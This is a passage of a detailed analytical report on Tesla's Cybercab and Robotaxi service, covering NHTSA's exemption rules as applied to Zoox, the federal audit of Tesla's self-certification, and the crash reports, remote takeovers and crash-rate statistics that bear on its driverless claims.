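4. Compliance would prevent the company from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as a compliant one.

The hardship ground is open only to companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year, which excludes Tesla. On the other three grounds, an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and lasts up to two years, though NHTSA can renew it. MEMA (2026), a trade association of vehicle suppliers, described the law in terms of new safety features in its comment on Zoox's application, but Zoox relied on the fourth ground, equal overall safety.

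That ground involves comparing whole vehicles, so a car can fall short on one item if it makes up for it elsewhere. A car without mirrors might qualify if its sensors detect a person behind it at least as reliably as a driver using mirrors would. The applicant must explain how its vehicle differs from a compliant one and support its claim of equal safety with test results and reasoning.

NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act. It can then attach any terms it considers appropriate, according to its notice about Zoox in the Federal Register (2026), and some may last for the vehicle's useful life. NHTSA can also reserve the right to change the operating terms later by public letter, so it can start cautiously and widen the permission as evidence comes in.

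### From Nuro to Zoox

In 2020 NHTSA exempted a low-speed driverless delivery vehicle made by the startup Nuro, the only such application it had granted by October 2024. General Motors applied for an exemption for a driverless shuttle in early 2022 and withdrew the application in July 2024, still without a decision, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's Vow to Make Lots of Robotaxis Conflicts With US Rules* (2024).

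Zoox at first certified its own vehicle, as Tesla later did. Gear Live dates the certification to July 2022 and the start of NHTSA's investigation to March 2023. Just Auto dates the investigation to 2022, but the investigation's file number, AQ23001, fits 2023. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi* describes the long exchange between the company and the agency that followed.

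The dispute ended in August 2025 with a different kind of exemption, for research and demonstrations. NHTSA had recently opened that program to vehicles built in the United States and promoted it as a simpler and faster way to put noncompliant vehicles on the road. In its application, Zoox stressed that it owned its vehicles, did not sell them and would keep them under its direct control at all times.

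The permission covered only the vehicles on an attached list, and NHTSA barred Zoox from selling them, transferring them or using them for rides that earned revenue. Zoox also had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met all applicable federal standards. In return, Zoox could operate them lawfully, and NHTSA closed the investigation. The condition about the statements suggests that NHTSA did not accept Zoox's certification, but the agency settled without formally deciding whether the vehicles had complied with the law.

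Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption on 22 August 2025, about two weeks after the settlement. NHTSA's *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025) announced the application that September. The agency then asked for more information about the vehicle, its driving system and its operations, and in March 2026 it gave the public 30 days to comment. It granted the exemption on 29 July 2026, just over 11 months after Zoox applied.

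Zoox's application covered parts of eight standards: windshield defrosting (No. 103), wipers and washers (No. 104), lamps (No. 108), rear visibility (No. 111), brakes (No. 135), interior impact (No. 201), glazing (No. 205) and crash protection (No. 208). Zoox wrote that its vehicle lacks the brake pedal required by No. 135 because no human will ever drive it. Tesla could also say that the Cybercab is meant to run without a human driver, but Zoox treated this as a reason to request an exemption.

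The Cybercab would not necessarily need relief from all eight standards. Zoox's passengers sit in two rows facing each other, which may explain part of its request for relief on interior impact and crash protection. Zoox did not ask for relief from No. 126, on stability control, or No. 102, on gear displays. It must have concluded that its vehicle meets those standards or that they do not apply, so Zoox had to make some legal judgments itself even though it sought an exemption.

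The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox may charge for rides but may not sell the vehicles to the public. It must file extra reports on crashes and on vehicles that stop where they should not, and NHTSA will adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles behave (Roy, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, Reuters). The agency will do this through what it calls Operational Authorizations, which it can expand as the driving system matures. Zoox still needed state approvals before it could charge riders in Las Vegas and San Francisco, according to Smart Cities Dive.

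### The cap and Tesla's plans

The exemption limit of 2,500 vehicles a year is far below Tesla's planned production. At the capacity of 125,000 Cybercabs a year that Tesla listed in July 2026, its Texas plant would reach the limit in about a week. At Tesla's long-term goal of two million a year, it would take about 11 hours. Axios connected Tesla's position to this limit, since a car that already complies needs no exemption and is not subject to the limit.

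The cap would not have limited Tesla in 2026, however. The company had 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas list in late November, fewer than half the number an exemption could have covered. An exemption would instead have meant waiting for a decision and accepting conditions. Tesla might have had an answer before its September launch if it had applied soon after unveiling the car in October 2024, but General Motors had just given up after waiting more than two years, so Tesla had little reason to expect a quick decision. Terms like Zoox's would also have ruled out the customer orders that Tesla opened in November 2026, although NHTSA could have chosen other terms, because the law allows a company to sell exempted vehicles.

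The Next Web used Nevada to illustrate the appeal of self-certification. Tesla asked to run 5,000 robotaxis there and received permission for 10. The example is a weak guide to Part 555 because Nevada was deciding on a state permit, whereas NHTSA gave Zoox the largest number the federal law allows. The Next Web also wrote of self-certification "for up to 1,000 cars", but Tesla's certification has no upper limit, and 1,000 was NHTSA's estimate of how many Cybercabs existed.

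### The federal audit

NHTSA opened Audit Query AQ26002 on 3 September 2026, the day Cybercabs entered commercial service, to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification. The agency said "Public Information" had prompted the inquiry, and no crash was involved. Tesla had told NHTSA that it would gradually add vehicles and locations.

A week later, on 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a legal demand for answers. The agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, signed the order, which contains 21 requests, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). A responsible Tesla officer had to swear that the answers were complete and accurate.

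Lambert wrote that $139 million was at stake. That is the maximum penalty for a related series of violations, and the order applies it to a failure to answer fully. A false certification would be a separate violation. Scott (2026) reported in *NHTSA Presses Tesla* that the daily maximum is $27,874, so a single unanswered request would take more than 13 years to reach the cap. NHTSA could reach it sooner by counting each request separately, but the $139 million figure makes the immediate threat look larger than it is.

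Some requests are routine, such as those about the fleet's size, the cities it serves, and its speed and road limits. Others cover the requirements that mention or assume a driver, including those for dashboard warning lights, mirrors and turn signals. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* gives the fullest account of the order and identifies the most important requests by number.

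In Request 10, NHTSA asks Tesla to identify each requirement it set aside as inapplicable and to justify each decision in full. Tesla's case is stronger for some requirements than for others, and separate justifications prevent it from relying on the general observation that the car has no human driver.

In request 9, NHTSA demands any information indicating that the Cybercab does not comply, including tests and analyses that Tesla considers invalid. An internal test or memo that contradicted the certificate would be important evidence of whether Tesla used reasonable care. Tesla may have had sound reasons for rejecting such a test, but NHTSA wants to judge them itself. NHTSA may learn less about the legal questions than the engineering ones, because Tesla's lawyers probably wrote much of the legal analysis, which the company may be able to withhold as privileged.

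NHTSA was bluntest in request 19, on the foot brake. It quoted the requirement in No. 135, reminded Tesla that no manufacturer can certify compliance without a foot-operated service brake, and asked for a detailed explanation of how the Cybercab complies. NHTSA had taken the same view in its 2016 letter to Google, so Tesla knew, or could have known, the agency's position before certifying the car. The order stated that position but did not find a violation. NHTSA had not yet received Tesla's answer, and a court might not agree with the agency.

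### Temporary controls

In requests 5 to 7, NHTSA asks whether a human can drive the Cybercab with temporary, removable controls, whether Tesla relied on them or on other driver equipment when it certified the car, and if so, for which standards. It also asks how removing such equipment would be lawful. Federal law forbids a manufacturer to knowingly make inoperative any part it installed to comply with an applicable standard.

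Carscoops noted that the questions do not prove Tesla used temporary controls this way. Tesla has said it fitted some Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals to validate safety systems, which leaves at least three possibilities.

Tesla may have used the controls only as test equipment, much as a laboratory attaches a steering machine to a car for the skid test. The machine does not become part of the car, and unplugging it afterward does not disable any of the car's equipment. In that case, Tesla would not have violated the ban on removing equipment. But the cars that carry passengers would never have had a foot control, so Tesla would need another justification for certifying them under No. 135, most likely that the requirement does not apply.

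A riskier practice would be to fit the controls to each production car, certify it, and remove them before it entered service. The car would have a foot control when Tesla attached the label. But Tesla would gain nothing by fitting that control unless No. 135 requires it, in which case the law forbids removing it. Either way, Tesla would still have to argue that the requirement does not apply to a Cybercab carrying passengers.

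Tesla might also argue that a detachable pedal satisfies the standard, since No. 135 requires a "foot control" but does not say it must be permanent. This is the most favorable reading of the facts for Tesla, and it is consistent with NHTSA's description of the cars as lacking "permanently attached" controls. But a pedal stored in a depot cannot activate the brakes of a car in traffic. If the pedal stayed in the car and an occupant could use it, passengers would have a control that Tesla designed the car to do without.

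### Tesla's confidential reply

Tesla had until 30 September to answer. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October, Rivers reported. The public version of Tesla's answer contains one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

NHTSA's lawyers have to assess that claim. Under Part 512 of the federal regulations, a company that wants confidential treatment sends its material to the Office of the Chief Counsel with a cover letter, supporting information and a signed certificate. The lawyers then decide whether the material qualifies, mainly under the part of the Freedom of Information Act that protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. During an earlier audit query, Tesla invoked that protection in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) for pages and files it had marked individually.

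The Supreme Court made such claims easier to win in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It is enough that the company customarily keeps the commercial information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Tesla's brake data and engineering drawings probably meet that test. Its claim is less convincing for facts a rider could see, such as whether the cars in service carry a detachable pedal. The list of standards that Tesla considers inapplicable falls in between. It would not help a competitor build a better car, but Tesla's reasoning could help one avoid the 2,500-vehicle cap, which has commercial value.

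The blanket claim is weak evidence that Tesla has something to hide. Tesla had made one before, in another investigation. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that no public version was available because Tesla's request covered the whole response. If NHTSA rejects all or part of the new claim, Tesla can ask it to reconsider and can sue to prevent disclosure. Anyone who has requested the reply under the Freedom of Information Act can sue if NHTSA withholds it. The Safety Act also lets NHTSA disclose confidential material when it is relevant to a proceeding under the act, so more could become public if the agency brought a formal case.

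NHTSA had not announced a decision on the certification by early December 2026. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition about Robotaxis speeding in school zones, which the agency began reviewing in October. That review concerns how the cars drive, so the certification audit's result would not resolve it.

### How the two positions compare

| As of early December 2026 | Zoox | Tesla |
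|---|---|---|
| Position on the federal standards | Its vehicle does not meet parts of eight | The Cybercab meets all that apply |
| NHTSA decision before paid rides | Yes | No |
| Public explanation | Application and answers, with redactions | None |
| Limit on numbers | 2,500 a year | None |
| Sale to the public | Barred | Open to selected buyers |
| End date | 31 July 2028 | None |

Zoox's decision to apply for an exemption does not prove that Tesla is wrong. A company may accept an exemption to end a long dispute or reassure its investors and still believe its original certification was sound. If Tesla's interpretation is correct, Zoox accepted a cap and a ban on sales that it could have avoided.

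NHTSA's decision to grant the exemption is better evidence. The agency had to conclude that complying with the standards would prevent Zoox from deploying its vehicle, which makes sense only if the standards apply to it. Those standards included Nos. 111 and 135, the two that cause Tesla the most trouble. NHTSA published that conclusion about five weeks before it opened the audit of Tesla. Tesla could reply, as it could about the proposed brake rule, that NHTSA was only removing doubt, but the agency's wording in request 19 makes that argument harder to defend for the foot brake.

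Outsiders can also assess Zoox's case more easily. Its application, appendices and answers to NHTSA were in the public docket, with the confidential parts removed, and the public could comment before the agency decided. Tesla may have equally good evidence that the Cybercab is safe without a brake pedal, since nothing in the audit so far suggests that the car brakes badly. But that evidence would support an exemption. Whether Tesla's certificate is true depends on how the standards apply, and Tesla has kept its explanation of that from the public.

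### How the audit could end

If NHTSA closed the audit without finding a violation, the existing Cybercabs would stay in service and Tesla could keep building more. Closing the audit would not amount to federal approval, and NHTSA could investigate again. But a manufacturer that saw Tesla go unchallenged would have little reason to accept the limits of Part 555, and Zoox might ask why it was still subject to them.

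If the Cybercab does not comply, Tesla could determine that itself and report it, or NHTSA could make the finding. NHTSA would announce an initial decision, let Tesla respond, and then order a recall if it was not persuaded. Tesla carries out many recalls by updating its cars' software. In 2025, for example, it reported that Cybertrucks running older software could make their parking lamps brighter than No. 108 allows, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V699* (2025). But software cannot add a foot pedal or a mirror, so Tesla would have to fit the parts, or replace or buy back any cars it had sold.

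A finding of noncompliance would affect production most, because Tesla could not lawfully sell new Cybercabs or put them into service until they complied. The effect on cars already carrying passengers is less certain, because a recall does not automatically take them off the road. Tesla would still be running a service with cars it knew were noncompliant, after assuring Texas that their driving systems complied with federal law. It could also face a penalty of up to $27,874 per car, or about $31 million for the 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas list in November, unless it could show that it had taken reasonable care.

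Tesla's one way to avoid the recall would be to ask NHTSA to declare the violation inconsequential to safety. It could point out that the agency wants to abolish the pedal requirement for such cars. But that ruling would excuse Tesla only from notifying owners and repairing cars, and would not allow it to build more. NHTSA also normally limits this relief to vehicles that had left the manufacturer's control before the company discovered the problem, and most Cybercabs belong to Tesla.

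An exemption could settle the matter as it did for Zoox, with Tesla withdrawing its claim of full compliance and NHTSA closing the audit. But it might not cover Cybercabs that Tesla has already built. NHTSA plans a rule that would let its administrator apply exemptions to vehicles built before the exemption took effect, which suggests that the current rules do not allow this. Until that rule is in force, Tesla could seek a demonstration exemption for those cars. If NHTSA set the same terms as it did for Zoox in 2025, they could carry passengers only for free, and Tesla would have to use Model Ys for paid rides. The cap would then apply to new Cybercabs, and Tesla would have to abandon mass production until the standards changed.

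The standards might change before the audit ends. Tesla could then certify new Cybercabs without relying on a disputed interpretation, as long as NHTSA had also dealt with mirrors and the stability test. The older cars would still have to meet the standards in force when Tesla built them. NHTSA could choose not to pursue violations of requirements it had since repealed, but Tesla would have no legal right to that leniency.

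Delay would therefore help Tesla by allowing time for new rules to arrive, but it would also increase its exposure to a recall as it built more cars under the old ones. The Zoox investigation lasted about 29 months. If the Cybercab audit took as long, it would end in early 2029, by which time Tesla could have built about 300,000 cars at its listed capacity. One earlier case is a poor basis for a forecast, and Tesla was not producing at that rate in 2026. Still, a recall would become much harder to carry out as the fleet grew.

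The dispute could also go to court. The Justice Department could sue to enforce the Special Order, collect penalties or stop Tesla from selling the car, and Tesla could challenge a recall order. The existing cars would probably keep running during the case unless a judge ordered otherwise. A judgment could settle whether a car with no human driver needs a foot brake, which NHTSA has so far addressed only in letters, proposals and its questions to Tesla. NHTSA may not want to spend years in litigation defending a requirement it is trying to repeal. Tesla has more to lose, since a ruling against it would apply to nearly every Cybercab it had built.

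## What the driving record shows

Neither certification required Tesla to show anyone how its cars drive, so the evidence for the Level 4 claim has to come from their record on the road. People discussing that record often merge three claims: that the cars drive with nobody aboard who could take over, that they drive without help from remote staff, and that they drive more safely than people. Only the first two are relevant to Level 4, which sets no standard for how well a system drives.

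The best evidence would be a complete log of the system's failures within its stated conditions, showing whether the car reached a safe stop by itself each time. Tesla does not publish one, so outsiders have to rely on mileage totals, crash reports and videos.

### Miles with nobody aboard to take over

Tesla counts paid miles and unsupervised miles separately. Its July 2026 shareholder letter charts paid miles without exact figures, and EVwire read the chart as showing about 2.4 million by the end of June. Tesla put the total at 2.5 million on the July earnings call, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Most of those miles are weak evidence for Level 4 because a Tesla employee was in the car. About 380,000 of them, or 15 percent, were unsupervised.

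| Date in 2026 | Unsupervised miles to date | Where Tesla gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | more than 380,000 | Earnings call |
| 3 September | 1 million | Cybercab launch event |
| 30 September | nearly 2 million | Third-quarter results |

Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* gives the July figure, and Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* gives the next. The last, nearly 3.2 million kilometers, comes from *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the quarterly results, which adds that the total was growing by a double-digit percentage each week.

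The early "unsupervised" miles had no occupant who could intervene, but a person was still watching. Electrek reported that when Tesla first took the monitors out of the cars, it put them in chase cars that followed behind. It is unclear whether the totals include test drives. One Electrek reader suspected that Tesla had added Cybercab testing to reach a million miles so quickly.

Even with those doubts, the mileage is good evidence that the system doesn't depend on an occupant. A system that regularly needed someone in the car to intervene could not have driven nearly two million miles with nobody there, unless remote staff intervened instead.

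### What Tesla has to report

The main public record of crashes comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers any crash in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash and which involved a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or property damage above a threshold. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. They must report an alleged crash even if they have not verified it or disagree with the account.

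The order does not require companies to report the size of their fleets or the miles driven. NHTSA therefore publishes crash counts rather than crash rates, and warns that a company with more crashes may have driven many more miles. One crash can also produce several reports, although the agency tries to match them.

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the software version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. The last is important because Level 4 is a claim about driving within that domain. Tesla excludes flooded streets from its domain, so a crash on one would be weaker evidence against its system than the same crash on a dry street.

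Until early 2026, NHTSA redacted every crash narrative at Tesla's request. DSHR's Blog's *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026), a critical commentary, quotes Electrek's February observation that no other operator of automated vehicles systematically requested this. Tesla later released the narratives, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* described two crashes in which a remote employee had been driving instead of the software. The redactions had hidden the remote driving, which is the fact most relevant to the SAE level.

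### The crashes so far

The fullest count comes from a newsletter critical of Tesla. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 43 Robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, based on NHTSA's reports.

| | Monitor aboard | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 19 | 24 |
| Crashes with a reported injury | 2 | 1 |
| Injury crashes involving a hospital | 1 | 1 |

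The driverless reports began in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. The tally lists no deaths.

Most of the crashes happened at low speed. Tesla's cars hit objects including poles and dumpsters, and one collision with an SUV happened at 0.4 mph, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). People can still get hurt at low speed. Tesla first reported a July 2025 collision with an SUV at 2 mph as property damage only, then revised the report months later to say that someone had gone to the hospital, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026).

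The one driverless injury crash in the tally appears to have been caused by a pothole in Dallas. A Model Y with two riders drove over it at about 29 mph near a work zone in September, and one rider claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces Tesla's summary of the incident, which NHTSA's file classes as a minor injury with hospitalization. A human driver who hit a pothole would seldom appear in crash statistics, but potholes and work zones are part of ordinary city driving, and a careful driver might have slowed down.

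Tesla reads the record much more favorably. On the July earnings call, Elluswamy said the unsupervised cars had had "zero notable incidents", and that the reported ones involved other road users hitting stationary Teslas. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) found the same pattern in the reports for mid-June to mid-July, which listed two incidents, both caused by human drivers who hit a stopped or parked car. Electrek objected that government files already contained at least 17 incidents by May. That comparison is unfair because nearly all of those crashes happened with monitors aboard, and Elluswamy was talking about unsupervised miles.

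Elluswamy's description still doesn't fit every case. In July, Walford (2026) covered four new Tesla reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, including one that Tesla had classed as a remote operator collision. Tesla may have left it out because a person was driving, or because nobody thought it notable. A month without a crash that Tesla caused is also less impressive than it sounds, since the driverless fleet had covered only about 380,000 miles in its first six months.

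### The Cybercab's first weeks

By mid-November NHTSA had eight Cybercab crashes on file, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026), which reposted the opening of Electrek's report. Four happened in driverless service in Austin, none above 5 mph. The other four happened with a test driver aboard and Tesla's driver assistance switched on.

The four driverless incidents seem to be those Loynds lists together: a Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph, another car collided with a Cybercab in a parking lot, a rear-end collision occurred in traffic, and a Cybercab crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb at 3 mph. Other drivers hit the Cybercab in two of these. The sidewalk incident is the most troubling, despite the low speed, because people walk there.

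The other four crashes took place in Austin, Lehi (Utah), Tampa and the Philadelphia area. In the Philadelphia crash, a Cybercab hit a car at 53 mph on a highway, and Tesla listed the injuries as unknown. Both crashes with a reported injury involved test drivers, according to Webtekno's Turkish summary, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. These are probably the Austin crash, at 5 mph, which led to a hospital visit, and the Lehi crash, at 11 mph, which did not.

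The reporting rules explain at least part of the contrast between the two groups, which Electrek took as a sign that speed is the program's biggest limitation. When driver assistance is engaged, a company has to report a crash only if it involves a death, an airbag deployment, a trip to the hospital or a vulnerable road user. A 3 mph scrape therefore has to be reported when the car is driverless but usually goes unreported when a test driver is aboard, so the supervised crashes on file will look more severe even if the cars drive identically.

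Tesla hasn't published separate mileage for the Cybercab, so nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate. The fleet was also tiny at first, and most of the Cybercabs on the Texas list by late November arrived too late to affect these figures much.

### How often remote staff drive

Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving. The earliest happened in Austin in July 2025, when a safety monitor asked for help and the remote operator accelerated to 8 mph and drove over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. In the third crash, which ArenaEV described, the car hit a stump in Houston.

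In four of the five crashes, Tesla said the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. It gave no reason for the takeover in the fifth. Tesla reported the driving system as "verified engaged" in all five, although a person was steering, and in two it left the remote operator out of the field for who was driving. The "engaged" entries may be innocent, because the order covers any crash within 30 seconds of the system's use. The missing operators are harder to excuse, because anyone relying on that field would have blamed the software.

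These crashes alone don't disprove the Level 4 claim, as Motorhead concedes, because Level 4 allows a remote person to take over once the car has stopped safely. But "could not proceed" may also describe a car that needed a human to get past an ordinary obstacle, and handling such obstacles is part of the system's job.

How much these remote takeovers matter depends on how often they happen, which crash reports don't show. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but that is because the reports only cover crashes. For each crash, Tesla's operators may have driven cars remotely ten times without trouble, or ten thousand times. A higher number would reflect better on the operators but weaken the claim that the software drives unaided.

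Tesla could settle this by publishing the number of remote takeovers per thousand miles and the reason for each. Its February 2026 filing to California regulators, which DSHR's Blog describes, was more general. Tesla said it employs remote operators in Austin and the Bay Area who hold US driver's licenses and have passed background checks and drug tests. It argued that its layers of human supervision made the service more reliable than Waymo's, and cited a December 2025 blackout in San Francisco as proof. This argument is sensible for a supervised service but awkward for Tesla, which had already labeled its Austin cars Level 4, a level at which human supervision should be unnecessary.

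Motorhead also found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. Waymo's remote staff advise the car but do not steer it, so its reports could hardly contain such a crash. The contrast is evidence that the companies operate differently, but it doesn't show which company's cars need help more often.

### Crash rates and how critics calculated them

The best-known estimate of Robotaxi's crash rate dates from February 2026, and Fortune (2026) repeated it. Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025. Electrek extended this to 800,000 by mid-January and divided it by the 14 crashes reported since launch:

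800,000 ÷ 14 ≈ 57,000 miles per crash

Headlines turned this into a crash rate four to eight times worse than that of human drivers. A ratio of four implies that a human crashes about once in 230,000 miles, and a ratio of eight about once in 460,000. The 230,000-mile figure comes from Tesla, which wants to show how much safer its driver assistance is than an average driver. Tesla says it divides the total miles Americans drive by an estimate of the vehicles involved in collisions, using federal data that include police-reported crashes. DSHR's Blog argued that Robotaxi should be compared with taxi drivers, whose crash rate one New York study put a third below that of other drivers. On that basis, a ratio of four becomes six.

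There are several problems with the estimate, and they pull in different directions:

- Paid miles leave out trips without a passenger, but cars can crash on those too. A study of Waymo's trips by Awad Abdelhalim of MIT, which a comment on DSHR's Blog quotes, found that about 44 percent of its miles were empty. If Tesla's share were the same, its cars would have driven about 1.4 million miles, or roughly 102,000 per crash.
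- Tesla's total for paid miles appears to include the Bay Area, while the 14 crashes happened in Austin. If so, the Austin cars drove fewer miles than the estimate assumes, and their crash rate was higher.
- The human baseline and the robotaxi count measure different things. Few drivers call the police about a bump at 1 mph, but a robotaxi company must report one if the damage is above the threshold.

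The last problem is probably the largest. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* lists reports from all automated-vehicle companies. Of the 50 newest reports in its mid-2026 table, 35 are from Waymo, and in 16 of those the Waymo car was not moving.

All 14 crashes also happened with monitors aboard, so the estimate is of limited use for judging the driverless service. That service had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. This is still almost three times the rate implied by Tesla's human baseline, though the comparison has the same mismatch in definitions.

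Tesla's driverless cars crashed less often per mile in August and September than they had through July, although Motorhead takes the jump in reported crashes in those two months as a sign that the service is getting worse. Tesla added 620,000 unsupervised miles in the 43 days between its July and September announcements. At that pace, it had reached a total of about 510,000 miles by the end of July, with nine driverless crashes, or one every 57,000 miles. In August and September, it had 15 over roughly 1.5 million miles, or one every 99,000.

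Based on Tesla's mileage figures, the crash rate fell, but this is not strong evidence of improvement. With only 24 crashes, chance could easily produce such a difference, and late reports could add to September's count.

### What two million miles can establish

A small number of serious crashes is reassuring only if the cars have driven far enough for such crashes to be likely. If serious crashes happen at a constant rate of *p* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about *e*^(−*pn*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a serious crash, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

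For deaths, the driverless record to the end of September gives:

3 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1.5 per million miles, or 150 per 100 million miles

About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. Two million miles without a death shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that Robotaxi's rate is below about 150 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 125 times the human rate. Nothing suggests that Robotaxi is anywhere near that dangerous, but to show with the same confidence that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, Tesla would need about 250 million miles without a death.

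Injury crashes are more common, so the record can bear more weight there. The rule of three would put the limit at 1.5 per million miles, but it requires a record with no injuries, and Tesla's has the Dallas pothole. With one event, the 95 percent bound rises to about 4.7/*n*:

4.7 ÷ 2,000,000 ≈ 2.4 per million miles

By federal estimates, a vehicle in the United States is involved in an injury crash very roughly once every million miles. The upper bound on Tesla's rate is higher than that whether or not the pothole incident counts, so the record doesn't show that Robotaxi is safer than human drivers.

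The record also doesn't show that Robotaxi is more dangerous, because it would be unsurprising whether the cars were as safe as an average driver or much safer. If they were exactly as safe, the expected number of injury crashes in two million miles would be two, with a 41 percent chance of one or none. If they caused 82 percent fewer injuries, the improvement Waymo reports for its own cars, the chance of at least one injury crash would still be 30 percent.

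The driverless fleet's two million miles are enough to reject some of the harsher claims about Tesla's software. In a passage quoted in the comments on DSHR's Blog, the writer Will Lockett used crowdsourced data from owners of Teslas with FSD. In city driving, they reported taking over to prevent a major incident, known as a critical disengagement, about every 869 miles. Lockett inferred that an unsupervised robotaxi would have one proper accident a week. At one accident per 869 miles, the driverless fleet would have had about 2,300 by the end of September, but Tesla reported 24 crashes of any kind. Robotaxi may run better software on easier routes, and many of the incidents that owners took over to prevent would probably never have happened.

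The limits could tighten quickly. If unsupervised mileage grew by 10 percent a week after September, it would have reached about 4.7 million miles in early December. Without another injury, the upper bound would then be one injury per million miles, about the same as the human average. But the mileage figure is an extrapolation, and Motorhead's count of crashes stops at September.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but Tesla keeps changing its software, its cars and the cities where it operates. A million easy miles in one suburb wouldn't show how well the same car drives in a downtown that is new to it.

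### The comparison with Waymo

Waymo has driven enough miles to compare injury crashes meaningfully. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to an analysis Fortune reported in November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo did the analysis itself, so its choice of "comparable" drivers deserves scrutiny. But a difference that large over so many miles is unlikely to be due to chance.

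Tesla's driverless total at the end of September was less than 1 percent of that mileage. Waymo's cars drive the dense streets of San Francisco, while The Standard described Tesla's service in July as often limited to outlying areas. At first, Tesla also kept its Austin Cybercabs off the road after 11 p.m., but it has since moved to 24-hour service in all its cities, according to Loynds. Easier roads and hours would tend to make Tesla's early record look better.

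Comparing total crash counts gives a very different result from Waymo's injury analysis. ArenaEV divided 125 million Waymo miles by 1,267 reported crashes and got one crash in about 98,600 miles, almost the same as the rate for Tesla's driverless cars in August and September. These similar rates don't show that the two are equally safe, because the crashes were reported under different rules. Waymo's count goes back to its early testing, and until June 2025 the standing order had no threshold for property damage, so companies had to report scrapes that they can now leave out. Tesla's driverless service has operated only under the looser rule. The count also treats someone bumping a parked car the same as a collision that breaks a passenger's leg.

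A fair comparison would count injury crashes per mile on similar roads, using the same definition of injury and including miles driven without passengers. Outsiders could make this comparison only if Tesla published its mileage by city and road type.

### Investigations of how the cars drive

NHTSA's only publicly known open file specifically about Robotaxi's driving began with a petition, which the agency received on 23 September 2026 and began reviewing on 9 October. The petitioner alleges that Robotaxi Model Ys and Cybercabs exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones while the driving system is engaged, and supplied three video links. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a summary from its defects office, estimates that 1,000 vehicles are involved and records no crashes or injuries.

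A petition is an allegation, and NHTSA opened the review only to decide whether to grant it. Granting it would start an investigation, which could end without a finding. Federal law gives the agency 120 days from filing to decide, or until about 21 January 2027, but it often takes longer.

The allegation is plausible. School-zone limits change with the time of day or a flashing light, so a system that relies on a fixed map of speed limits could easily miss them. Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla employees who had labeled driving data, and five said they constantly saw robotaxis exceed speed limits, according to an account quoted on DSHR's Blog. Still, three videos can't show how often it happens. If the allegation is true, it is evidence that the system drives poorly, but it doesn't change the system's SAE level.

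NHTSA had looked at Robotaxi once before. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) reported on the agency's questions about apparent traffic violations within days of the June 2025 launch. The service then had about a dozen Model Ys, each with a safety monitor aboard.

Larger investigations concern FSD (Supervised) in customers' cars. One covers dozens of incidents in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and it was still open in September 2026, Condon reported. NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions in December 2025. Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible traffic violations and could process about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Many of those records will not involve violations, because Tesla found them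 with a broad keyword search. The agency gave Tesla five more weeks for that part of its response.

These cases are only indirect evidence about Robotaxi, since a customer's car may run different software and has a driver to catch its mistakes.

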